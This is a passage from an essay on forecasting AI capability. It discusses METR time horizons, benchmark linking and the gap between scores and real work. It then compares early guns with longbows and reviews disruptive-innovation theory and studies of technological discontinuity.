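It is hard to say what a task of 146 million work-years would be. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The task in the 2036 row would take a million people 146 years, and if they could easily divide it among themselves, it would no longer count as one task.

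If this trend continued, the tasks from about 2030 on would take one person longer than a working life, so researchers could not time anyone completing them. They could time teams instead, but large teams spend much of their effort on coordination. The same project would then have a different length depending on how many people worked on it and how well their managers organised them.

Timing people is already difficult. At the start of 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. Doing the same for fifty tasks of one work-year each would take 100 work-years.

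The horizon could also rise sharply, and even become infinite, while capability rose at an ordinary pace. If a model completed more than half of the tasks at every length, its curve would never fall to 50 percent and *h* would have no finite value. A model just short of that point might be only slightly less capable. Capability could also keep rising for decades after *h* had stopped being a meaningful measure of it.

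Even for short tasks, multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly the same for 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has data on how difficulty changes between tasks that take one work-year and tasks that take ten.

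Errors in the human task times affect METR's estimates of AI time horizons more than they affect the estimated doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the present pace, that is about four months of progress, so it matters far less to a long forecast than the assumption that doubling continues.

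### A curve that levels off

METR's data are also compatible with a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Growth on that curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards. The curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, because the two fits minimise different kinds of error.

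Ge and colleagues suppose that AI capability is the product of several technologies multiplied together, each of which follows its own S-curve. For example, developers first improved language models by training them on more text, and then by training them to reason step by step before answering. If each technology starts improving as the previous one levels off, their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove that it levels off once the last technology does. On this account, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs, and we can't tell from past data how many are left.

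Later results count against the simple S-curve. An S-curve grows fastest halfway to its ceiling. On this curve, that point came two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling is less than about five hours. The best model had already reached about five hours when Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, and the November figure is 27 hours, although on different tasks.

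But Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the evidence for continued exponential growth is, not to make a forecast, and they consider such growth plausible. METR's reason for not fitting an S-curve partly supports them. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, and points out that with only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to conclude from the data either that there is a particular ceiling, such as five hours, or that there is none.

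### Joining many tests into one scale

If every test covers only a narrow band of difficulty, one remedy is to link many tests. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Suppose an old model has scores on tests A and B, and a newer one has scores on B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the two models are. Given that gap, their scores on A and C show how much harder C is than A. A computer then fits the S-curve formula to all the scores at once to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope.

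The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The scale also matches METR's time horizons fairly well, and 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons doubling every four or five months.

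This method improves on following one test at a time because a saturated benchmark no longer ends the record, provided that enough models have been tested on both it and its successors. The method still depends on the tests that exist, and it is weakest for the hardest ones, which matter most for forecasting. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

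A single score combined from many benchmarks also can't show how a model's abilities vary between kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its combined score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Combining benchmarks doesn't correct a bias they share, either. If nearly all 38 favour tasks that a machine can mark, the combined score will too.

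Fifty years at 0.55 units a year would add 27.5 units and put the best models of the mid-2070s at about 30. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1 unit apart. No existing test comes anywhere near 30, and nobody can name a task that a model at 30 could do but a model at 20 could not.

### An audit of the forecasting record

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data would not support the attempt, and explained why in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa examined 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, using evidence up to 12 August. Many forecasts relate capability to the computing power used in training, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of that computing power and a METR time horizon. Companies had disclosed too little about most of the closed systems, and METR's published horizons covered none of the 35 systems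 whose weights anyone can download.

Most of the quantitative evidence also came from one source, METR's time horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 results (73 percent). These results share tasks, methods and possible mistakes, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations. Costa, who worked alone, picked the systems by hand and warns that the sample isn't a census, so the percentages describe only that sample. But the complaint about relying on few sources is hard to dismiss, since this section also relies heavily on METR.

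Costa then checked how well scores from old and new versions of a test can be linked. For seven models tested on both versions of METR's task set, one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Detecting a 10 percent distortion in such a link would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

Small distortions could compound into a large one over fifty years. If each test lasts two years, a fifty-year record needs 25 tests and 24 links between them. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but if every link stretched the scale by 10 percent, a year of progress at the end would look almost ten times as large as an identical year at the start.

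### The gap between scores and work

A scale that stayed consistent for fifty years would still have to measure something people care about. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform on tests before release and how they perform in real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives figures on this. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By comparison, the best public models finished about half of METR's tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours.

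The gap looks wider when the standard is 80 percent success. For 1 September, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes for its own work. Naam also finds the gap growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

Some of the difference comes from how people define the tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, so a two-hour task in its set may take much less time for an employee who knows the project well. Staff may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible for anyone. Quality matters too, since METR found that its agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole and not only by automatic checks. Hong reports that models doing research at Epoch AI reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble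 picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

AI is also improving at work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings are more relevant than scores on checkable puzzles, but they have no fixed unit, so nobody can extrapolate a trend from them.

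### Forecasts over one to three years

Benchmarks can still be useful for short forecasts. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to that, although METR changed the tasks in between.

METR's earlier trend did fairly well, depending on which part a forecaster extended. Starting from tasks of 50 minutes in March 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 6 hours for November 2026. A doubling time of four months, closer to the pace of the newest models then, gives about 27 hours. A forecaster who chose the slower trend would have guessed too low by a factor of four or five after only twenty months, but would still have been right that AI would soon handle tasks several times longer.

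Extrapolation works best when current models score near the middle of a test's range, developers keep working on the same kinds of task, and the next version of the test resembles the last. METR's software tasks met those conditions reasonably well in 2025 and 2026. ARC-AGI-3 did not meet them in March 2026, so even an eight-month forecast from its scores would have been little more than a guess.

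The uncertainty also grows quickly within the range where the method works. In October 2025, Ho and colleagues projected the trend on their joined scale three years ahead and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028. Their 95 percent interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks and assumes that the trend continues.

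## What would an archer's standards have said about the first guns?

METR's time horizons and ARC Prize's games are only a few years old, so nobody can yet check whether what they measure will still matter in fifty years. Weapons have a long enough history for such a check. When European soldiers began to carry guns in the fourteenth century, their armies already had a good missile weapon in the bow. Plenty of people knew how to judge a bow, and they could compare the two weapons' rate of fire, range and reliability. By those standards the first guns were terrible. Guns still fired more slowly than bows in the 1720s, more than a century after the English had given up the longbow.

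The comparison with AI is only an analogy, but it is useful because both cases involve people judging a new technology by standards that developed around an older one, and we already know how guns turned out.

### Bows and guns in figures

*Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) analysed more than 120 infantry weapons, from the medieval bow to the assault rifle, for the US Army's research laboratory. The table gives its figures for seven of them. The handgonne was little more than a metal tube on a stock, and the harquebus was the shoulder gun that followed it. The Brown Bess was the standard British musket of the eighteenth century.

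| Weapon | Year | Shots a minute | Effective range | Speed | Projectile mass | Energy per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 5 | 75 m | 47 m/s | 102 g | 113 J |
| Handgonne | 1350 | 0.5 | 25 m | 149 m/s | 38 g | 422 J |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 1 | 50 m | 240 m/s | 28 g | 801 J |
| Wheel lock musket | 1595 | 1 | 75 m | 456 m/s | 30 g | 3,120 J |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3 | 75 m | 457 m/s | 32 g | 3,350 J |
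| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 7 | 270 m | 437 m/s | 20 g | 1,890 J |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 700 | 550 m | 900 m/s | 4 g | 1,660 J |

The last column is the kinetic energy of the arrow or bullet as it leaves the weapon, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. For the longbow that is

½ × 0.1023 kg × (47 m/s)² ≈ 113 joules.

In 1350 an archer could shoot ten arrows in the time a gunner took to fire once, and could shoot from three times as far away. Nearly four centuries later, the Brown Bess musket still fired more slowly than the bow and had the same effective range as the bow. But even the early handgonne's ball carried almost four times as much energy as an arrow, and the Brown Bess's carried about thirty times as much.

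When guns overtook bows therefore depends heavily on the measure. Another measure is energy per shot multiplied by shots per minute, which gives 565 joules a minute for the longbow, 211 for the handgonne and 801 for the harquebus.

| Measure | First gun in the table to beat the longbow |
|---|---|
| Energy per shot | Handgonne, 1350 |
| Energy per minute | Harquebus, 1455 |
| Effective range | Berdan rifle, 1870 |
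| Shots per minute | Berdan rifle, 1870 |

Suppose an archer in 1455 had wanted to know when guns would match a bow's five shots a minute. Guns' rate of fire had doubled in the previous 105 years, from one shot every two minutes to one a minute. If guns kept gaining half a shot a minute every 105 years, they would catch up in about 2295. If their rate kept doubling, they would catch up in about 1700. Guns passed five shots a minute between the Brown Bess and the Berdan, so the 1700 forecast was fairly good. But both dates were poor guides to when armies would stop using bows, because the English had largely stopped by 1600.

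The same exercise gives a much better forecast when applied to range. It predicts that guns would match the bow's range between about 1515 and 1560, and in the table they match it with the musket of 1595. An archer who happened to choose range would have looked perceptive, but nobody in 1455 had a good reason to choose it over rate of fire. AI forecasters also have to choose a measure before anyone knows which one will matter.

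### How far to trust the figures

The speeds of the later guns are the most reliable numbers in the table, because people have fired surviving examples and measured them. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall (1995), in *Material Culture and Military History*, report tests on fourteen weapons made between 1571 and the later eighteenth century, from the armoury at Graz in Austria. The Austrian army clamped the weapons in frames, set off the powder electrically and tracked 325 shots with electronic instruments. One, a wheel lock made in Augsburg in about 1595, fired a 30-gram ball at 456 metres a second. Kott and colleagues give the same figures for their wheel lock, so the measurement very probably comes from this gun.

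Effective range is a much less exact measure because it depends on judgment. Kott and colleagues define it as the distance at which a soldier has an "acceptable" chance of hitting and disabling an enemy. At Graz, eight smoothbore long guns hit a man-sized target at 100 metres with between 33 and 61 percent of their shots, even without shaking hands to disturb the aim. A smoothbore barrel has no spiral grooves to steady the ball, so the ball leaves with an unpredictable spin that makes it curve in flight, and better marksmanship could not correct this.

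A musket's usefulness also depended on the size of the target. In eighteenth-century trials, soldiers fired at a target about 30 metres long and 2 metres high, roughly the size of an enemy battalion's front. According to a later summary, they hit it with 60 percent of their shots at 75 metres and 40 percent at 150. Krenn and colleagues suspect these results are optimistic. Still, a commander facing a dense line of infantry could use muskets well beyond the range at which they were effective against one man.

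Some values in the data behind the table are educated guesses. Lawrence, in *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, describes how Kott handled a seventeenth-century horseman, not among the seven weapons above, who carried both a light gun and a sword. Kott invented a projectile mass and speed somewhere between those of a bullet and a sword blow, and set the rate of fire at 30 a minute because that was about how fast the horseman could swing the sword. Lawrence also points out that the rates of fire are cyclic, meaning the fastest the weapon can fire, whether or not it can keep up that rate. At 700 rounds a minute, an M27 would empty a 30-round magazine in under three seconds.

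The longbow's figures are the most open to dispute. An archer could send a light arrow several hundred yards, but few people have considered that range useful in battle. Historians also disagree about what the weapon achieved. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, credits English longbowmen with decimating French heavy cavalry at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. The military historian Kelly DeVries's 1997 essay *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* challenges the belief that the longbow alone decided such victories. If DeVries is right, the longbow set a lower standard for guns than the table suggests, though nobody disputes that the first guns loaded very slowly.

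### Smythe against Barwick

England kept the longbow longer than its neighbours kept their bows, so its argument over bows and guns came late, and soldiers who knew both weapons carried it on in print. In a book printed in 1590, Sir John Smythe compared archers with gunners on how quickly they could shoot, how often their weapons failed, and how much harm they did.

On the first, Smythe estimated that an archer could shoot four or five arrows before a harquebusier had reloaded, which is close to the five to one in the table. He added that soldiers who loaded faster did so by not aiming and by leaving out the wadding that held the ball against the powder, and he considered them more useful for scaring crows.

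His list of the ways a gun could fail is long and convincing. Rain and snow wetted the powder, and wind blew it out of the pan. The slow-burning match that lit the powder could go out, or hang too low and miss it. If a soldier let the muzzle dip, the ball could roll out, and after seven or eight quick shots the barrel grew dangerously hot. A bow could fail only by breaking or snapping its string, and archers carried spare strings.

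On the harm guns did, Smythe reported skirmishes lasting for hours in which the two sides fired many thousands of bullets at close range but killed or wounded fewer than thirty men in total. He mocked English officers who claimed that musketeers could break up enemy formations at 400 yards or more. He wrote that experienced Spanish captains didn't allow volleys at more than half that distance.

Humfrey Barwick, who had served in France and the Low Countries, answered Smythe in about 1592 with *A breefe discourse, concerning the force and effect of all manuall weapons*. He disagreed with Smythe on nearly everything. The book's full title refers to the "disability" of the longbow compared with weapons "of greater force now in use" (in modern spelling). The Bow vs. Musket blog's *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015) summarises his view that the musket had greater range, accuracy and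 killing power. Barwick had grown up shooting the longbow, so he can't have preferred guns simply because he didn't understand bows.

The Graz results partly support Smythe on accuracy but not on force. His comparison was also uneven, because he described the bow in the hands of strong, practised men with well-kept equipment, and the gun in wet weather in the hands of careless ones. Good archers were getting harder to find by then. According to *The Medieval English Longbow*, a university thesis, Smythe thought the longbows of his day far inferior to those of Edward III and Henry V. He also loved archery for reasons that had little to do with its effect on the enemy. He believed it kept men sober, and blamed soldiers back from the Low Countries for bringing in heavy drinking just as they tried to get rid of the bow. He was still drilling archers in Essex in 1596.

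But most of what Smythe said about guns was true. A reader in 1590 could have accepted every fault he listed and still been wrong to conclude that the bow had a future.

### Why armies changed anyway

Guns could be useful without beating bows in open battle. According to Peifer, gunpowder weapons first appeared in European warfare in the 1320s and 1330s and for decades were used mostly in sieges, alongside catapults that worked about as well. Meanwhile, the price of powder fell by half in the last decades of the fourteenth century, and from the 1420s makers learned to form it into grains, which made it stronger and slower to spoil. Even Smythe thought muskets excellent for attacking and defending towns. By the time people argued about whether guns should replace bows in the field, armies had been learning to make and use guns for over two hundred years.

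Armour gave commanders a reason to want more force. Smythe wrote that many horsemen and officers in the Low Countries wore armour that could stop a harquebus ball. Although he championed the bow, he conceded that the Duke of Alba, who governed there for Spain, brought in more musketeers because no armour a man could wear would stop a musket. Yet in his three comparisons Smythe gave no separate weight to piercing armour, even though that was the reason Alba wanted muskets.

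The Graz tests complicate this. A pistol ball carrying 907 joules went through a sixteenth-century breastplate at 8.5 metres, but used up all its energy doing so and stopped in the linen behind. The testers thought a man wearing the plate would only have been bruised. An arrow in the table has an eighth of that energy, but the two aren't directly comparable because a narrow arrowhead needs less energy than a round ball to pierce the same plate. The testers also fired a musket from nine metres at a modern steel plate 3 millimetres thick. The ball got through, but left a cavity of 25 cubic centimetres in the soap block behind it, compared with 369 without the plate.

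Bert Hall, the historian among Krenn and colleagues, concludes from results like these that technical performance can't have been the main reason armies adopted guns. Good armour still protected its wearer except at very close range, and heavy cavalry declined only late in the sixteenth century, long after muskets arrived. Hall attributes much of that decline to horsemen with pistols, who could ride up close before firing. He suggests historians look instead at how cheap guns were and how little training they took.

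I would separate those two explanations because the evidence for them differs. Hall reports that a gun cost less than half as much as a crossbow. That helps explain why Continental armies gave up crossbows, but it does little to explain the decline of the longbow, which had no lock and almost no metal parts.

The evidence about training is stronger. World Archery's *The history of the English longbow* describes archers' skeletons with misshapen shoulder blades, which researchers attribute to pulling very heavy bows since childhood. Some historical bows may have needed a pull of over 200 pounds, and a recruit can't build the strength for that quickly. A gun gets its force from the powder, so a weak or tired soldier can fire it with as much force as a strong one.

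Bow vs. Musket's *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017) disputes this. It quotes Thomas Kellie, who wanted armies to keep the bow partly because it was easier to teach. An untrained man with a musket, Kellie warned, "may spoile himselfe and many about him". Deutschlandmuseum's *Matchlock musket* counts up to 30 separate movements in loading, which limited even a trained musketeer to two rounds a minute. But Kellie was writing about how long it takes to make a beginner safe, while the usual argument is about how long it takes to make one as good as the archers at Agincourt. A bow may well be quicker than a musket to learn to use safely and still take far longer to master.

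This meant that a ruler who lost a thousand archers couldn't replace them by the next summer. According to World Archery, keeping a standing army of practised archers was too difficult when wars were seasonal. Good bows also depended on imported wood. Henry VIII's agents bought yew in Italy, Austria and Poland, and surviving documents record orders for 40,000 staves at a time.

Finally, tactics made the gun's slowness matter less. Musketeers couldn't defend themselves against cavalry while reloading, so armies put them next to men with long pikes. Smythe described ranks of gunners kneeling under the pikes and holding their fire until the horsemen were a few yards away. The Spanish *tercio* combined pikemen, swordsmen and gunners in one formation. In 1494 armoured horsemen still made up at least half of the French army that invaded Italy. By the middle of the next century, Peifer reports,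 French foot soldiers outnumbered cavalry by six to one. A test of one archer against one musketeer wouldn't have shown most of this, because musketeers were meant to fight alongside other troops.

Historians still disagree about how much each of these causes mattered. Esper (1965), in *The Replacement of the Longbow by Firearms in the English Army*, makes the best-known case that the longbow was still the better weapon when the English gave it up. *The Medieval English Longbow* takes the same view and attributes the change to a decline in archery practice. Bow vs. Musket accuses Esper of misrepresenting Barwick, particularly by claiming that Barwick meant ranges of about a dozen yards. Gervase Phillips has questioned whether the English were behind at all in the early sixteenth century, since they beat armies that used the supposedly more modern pike at Stoke Field in 1487 and Flodden in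 1513.

A forecaster doesn't need to settle this disagreement. Esper may be right that the bow was the better weapon and lost because too few people could use it, or Barwick may be right that the gun was already better in battle and its critics had misjudged it. Either way, nobody in 1500 could have predicted which weapon armies would carry in 1600 by counting arrows per minute.

### Franklin's bows

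Nearly two centuries after Smythe, Benjamin Franklin made some of the same arguments. On 11 February 1776 he wrote to General Charles Lee proposing that the American rebels use pikes and bows, which he called "good weapons not wisely laid aside". *Bows and Arrows* (Harrington, 2013) reproduces his reasons. He argued that a man could shoot as accurately with a bow as with a common musket, and could loose four arrows in the time it took to load and fire one bullet, with no smoke to hide his target. The sight of incoming arrows frightened the enemy, and an arrow that hit a man anywhere put him out of action until someone pulled it out. Bows were also easier to get than muskets and ammunition.

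Franklin's figure of four arrows for every bullet was high. A Brown Bess could fire three shots a minute, so an archer would have had to shoot twelve arrows a minute, more than twice the rate that Kott and colleagues give. By their figures, the bow's advantage in rate of fire had shrunk from ten to one in 1350 to five to three against the Brown Bess.

In another way Franklin's case was stronger than Smythe's, because soldiers had mostly stopped wearing armour. He asked how much more damage arrows would do to unarmoured soldiers than they had done to the armoured French. Guns had helped to make armour useless, and once it was gone, the extra force of guns mattered less. If armies had chosen weapons only by what worked best against their current enemy, they might have gone back to the bow in the eighteenth century.

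Franklin's list doesn't mention that bows require trained archers. Hardly anyone in the colonies had spent years learning to draw a war bow, and the army needed men that year. Harrington found no record that anyone issued bows to American troops, and the need for bows faded once large supplies of arms arrived from France. The rebels did make thousands of pikes, which any blacksmith could produce.

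Calling the letter a bad forecast would be unfair. Franklin was looking for a way to arm soldiers who had no muskets, and he didn't claim that bows were the weapon of the future.

### After the musket

Smythe was right about the faults of early guns, and engineers took some 250 years to fix most of them, but armies used the guns in the meantime. Kott and colleagues single out three inventions from the 1820s to the 1840s. The percussion cap, a small metal cap that fired when struck, replaced the loose powder that wind and rain had often spoiled. The Minié ball expanded to grip the grooves of a rifled barrel, so soldiers could load an accurate gun quickly. The Dreyse gun loaded from the rear, which made reloading faster still. By 1870 the Berdan rifle could shoot faster and farther than the longbow.

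Energy per shot would also have been a misleading measure, though someone who knew this history in 1722 might have chosen it because guns had led on it from the beginning. The M27's bullet has half the energy of the Brown Bess's, and less momentum (mass times speed) than the medieval arrow, at 3.7 kilogram-metres per second against 4.8.

One reason is weight. A soldier can carry about eight M27 bullets for the weight of one Brown Bess ball, not counting powder and cartridge cases. Another is that a round ball slows down quickly in the air. The Graz data allow a comparison between the Augsburg musket of 1595 and an Austrian assault rifle of 1977. At the muzzle the musket ball carried 3,125 joules and the rifle bullet 1,764. After 100 metres the musket ball was down to about 1,240 and the rifle bullet to about 1,375, so the modern weapon hit harder at that distance although it started with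 much less. (Krenn and colleagues write in their summary that early bullets lost most of their energy within 30 to 50 metres. Their own measurements for this musket suggest a loss of about a quarter by 30 metres and 60 percent by 100.)

Muzzle energy was a reasonable measure of a gun when the target was a man in armour a few yards away. It became a worse guide as armour disappeared and soldiers fought at longer distances. AI researchers who replace a misleading benchmark with a better one could run into the same difficulty, because they can only judge which is better by what seems important at the time. Kott and colleagues found no regular trend in energy, range or rate of fire alone, so they combined speed, range, mass and rate of fire into one measure, with weights derived from all eight centuries of data.

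## Is the history of firearms a fair guide to AI?

Early guns were worse than bows on most of the measures that mattered to archers, and armies gave up bows anyway. The main objection to drawing a lesson about AI from this is that guns come to mind because they succeeded. Weapons that started out bad and never improved are mostly forgotten, so anyone looking for a precedent will tend to find a success.

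A forecaster needs to know how often a technology that starts out worse than its rival goes on to replace it:

success rate = (technologies that started out worse and won) / (all technologies that started out worse).

The history of guns adds one case to both the top and the bottom of this fraction, but we can't tell from it how many other cases belong at the bottom.

A poor start may also be too common to mean much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of new technologies succeed, and that 90 percent of the successes and 95 percent of the failures perform badly at first. The chance that a technology with a poor start will succeed is then

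(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percent, almost the same as before. If real technologies are anything like this, an archer was wrong to dismiss guns because they loaded slowly, but a gunner would have been just as wrong to see slow loading as a promising sign.

A fair test would use a sample of early, inferior technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. The closest substitutes come from research on business competition and sudden jumps in technology.

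### Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation

In 1995, Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced the best-known theory of how newcomers win with inferior products. According to *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015), established companies keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, who are usually the most profitable, until the products exceed what many other customers need. A newcomer then sells something simpler, and often cheaper, to people the established companies neglect. Mainstream customers consider it inferior and won't switch for a lower price alone. But the newcomer keeps improving the product, and they switch once it is good enough.

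Photocopiers are one of their examples. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling small personal copiers to these customers, and from there gradually won a large part of Xerox's main market.

Guns partly fit this pattern, since they were useful in sieges long before they replaced bows in open battle. But bows had not become better than commanders needed, because armour had improved too.

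Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases from two of Christensen's books and asked roughly 80 experts, mostly academics and historians of the industries, whether each case had four elements of the theory. They didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview, to avoid influencing the answers.

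| Element of the theory | Cases with it | Cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| The products came to exceed customers' needs | 17 | 60 |
| Established companies could have responded but failed to | 47 | 30 |
| Established companies lost substantial market share | 48 | 29 |
| All four | 7 | 70 |

Only seven of the 77 cases (9 percent) had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, about 4.5 cases would have had all four by chance, so seven is weak evidence that they belong together. Most cases lacked the second element. When King and Baatartogtokh asked a doctor whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods appeared, the doctor wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?"

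Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) points out that this is a very literal reading of the theory. Christensen and colleagues (2018) complain that many people still misunderstand its core concepts. A looser version without the second element would fit more cases, but at most 47. But King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) notes that the sample favoured the theory, because Christensen had chosen the cases to illustrate it.

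The fourth element matters most to a forecaster. Established companies lost substantial market share in 62 percent of the cases. That figure is probably too high for inferior newcomers in general, since these cases were supposed to be examples of disruption. It also doesn't quite measure how often newcomers succeeded, because some did well without displacing anyone, as catalogue sales did alongside department stores.

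Christensen and colleagues don't offer a success rate either. They write that many internet retailers of the late 1990s followed a disruptive path and only a few prospered. They don't count the failures as evidence against the theory, which is consistent with defining disruption by a company's path and not its outcome. The theory can therefore explain how an inferior newcomer might win, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how likely that is. King and Baatartogtokh reasonably conclude that managers should treat it as a warning, not a prediction.

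*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2011) uses a fairer sample of 36 technologies in seven markets. Those that entered with worse performance than the technology already in use rarely disrupted established firms. A technology that overtook a competitor in performance could also fall behind it again. Even this sample probably leaves out technologies that were too poor to reach a market.

### When the old technology also improves

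Bows improved little while guns got much better, but other old technologies have stayed ahead of their challengers. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt medical imaging that uses radiation. King and Baatartogtokh report that X-ray tomography improved instead and magnetic resonance imaging followed, leaving ultrasound with specialised uses such as prenatal care. Ultrasound works well, but it failed as a replacement because its rivals improved too.

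Christensen made a similar mistake about computer disk drives, the industry in which he had developed the theory. He and Joseph Bower warned that companies staying with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones. When Gary Marks, an executive at a drive manufacturer, disagreed in public, they replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. Marks was right, and by 2015 the larger formats dominated and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

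How well a technology appears to do also depends on what we compare it with. According to King, Christensen used the theory to play down the iPhone's prospects, then classed the phone as disruptive to personal computers instead of to other phones. The later description may well be correct, but a forecaster who can choose the rival afterwards can count almost any success as a newcomer beating an established technology.

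### How often progress jumps

History can also show how often a technology suddenly gets far ahead of its past trend. The research group AI Impacts studied this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The group measured a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 units five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

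AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a hundred years in 15. Excluding cases where the earlier trend was too unclear to show that progress had departed from it left 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) with a clear discontinuity of at least a hundred years. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

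Some famous inventions caused no discontinuity on the measure AI Impacts used. Rifles that loaded from the rear didn't suddenly raise the firing rate of guns, because other guns could already fire about as fast. From 1984 to 2018, the rating of the best chess program rose without a ten-year jump.

We can't use the 32 percent to estimate how often technologies in general make such jumps. AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts, and mostly investigated those that looked promising. It describes the result as a loose upper bound.

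The size of a discontinuity can also depend on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential. But a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, also fits the earlier ships. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors hadn't chosen them for sudden progress, and they included perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He counted 12 big discontinuities, equal to 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third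 of the big ones would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 percent.

This sample is better, but the measurement is less exact because it relies on one person's judgment. Sempere acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study argued that a broad category such as robotics is more likely to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms, because it contains many technologies. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24 percent of both broad and narrow categories, although medium-sized ones were more common in the broad ones.

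The commenter also asked which jumps would matter. A sudden improvement in AI's ability to diagnose cancer would have very different consequences from a sudden improvement in its ability to predict geopolitics. AI is such a broad category that a forecast of "a discontinuity in AI" could come true without our learning much about either.

Sempere's estimate for AI itself was a 30 percent chance that it is the kind of technology that has a large, clear discontinuity and, if so, a 2 percent chance of one each year. Over fifty years that comes to

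0.30 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percent. Sempere's general figures, 10 percent and 1 percent a year, give only about 4 percent. Most of the difference therefore comes from Sempere's view of AI and not from the historical sample, and Sempere says the adjustment wasn't made in a principled way.

Both studies look only for progress that came faster than expected, so technologies that slowed down or stopped don't count as discontinuities. The studies can help a forecaster judge how often a trend line will turn out too low.

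### Progress that stopped

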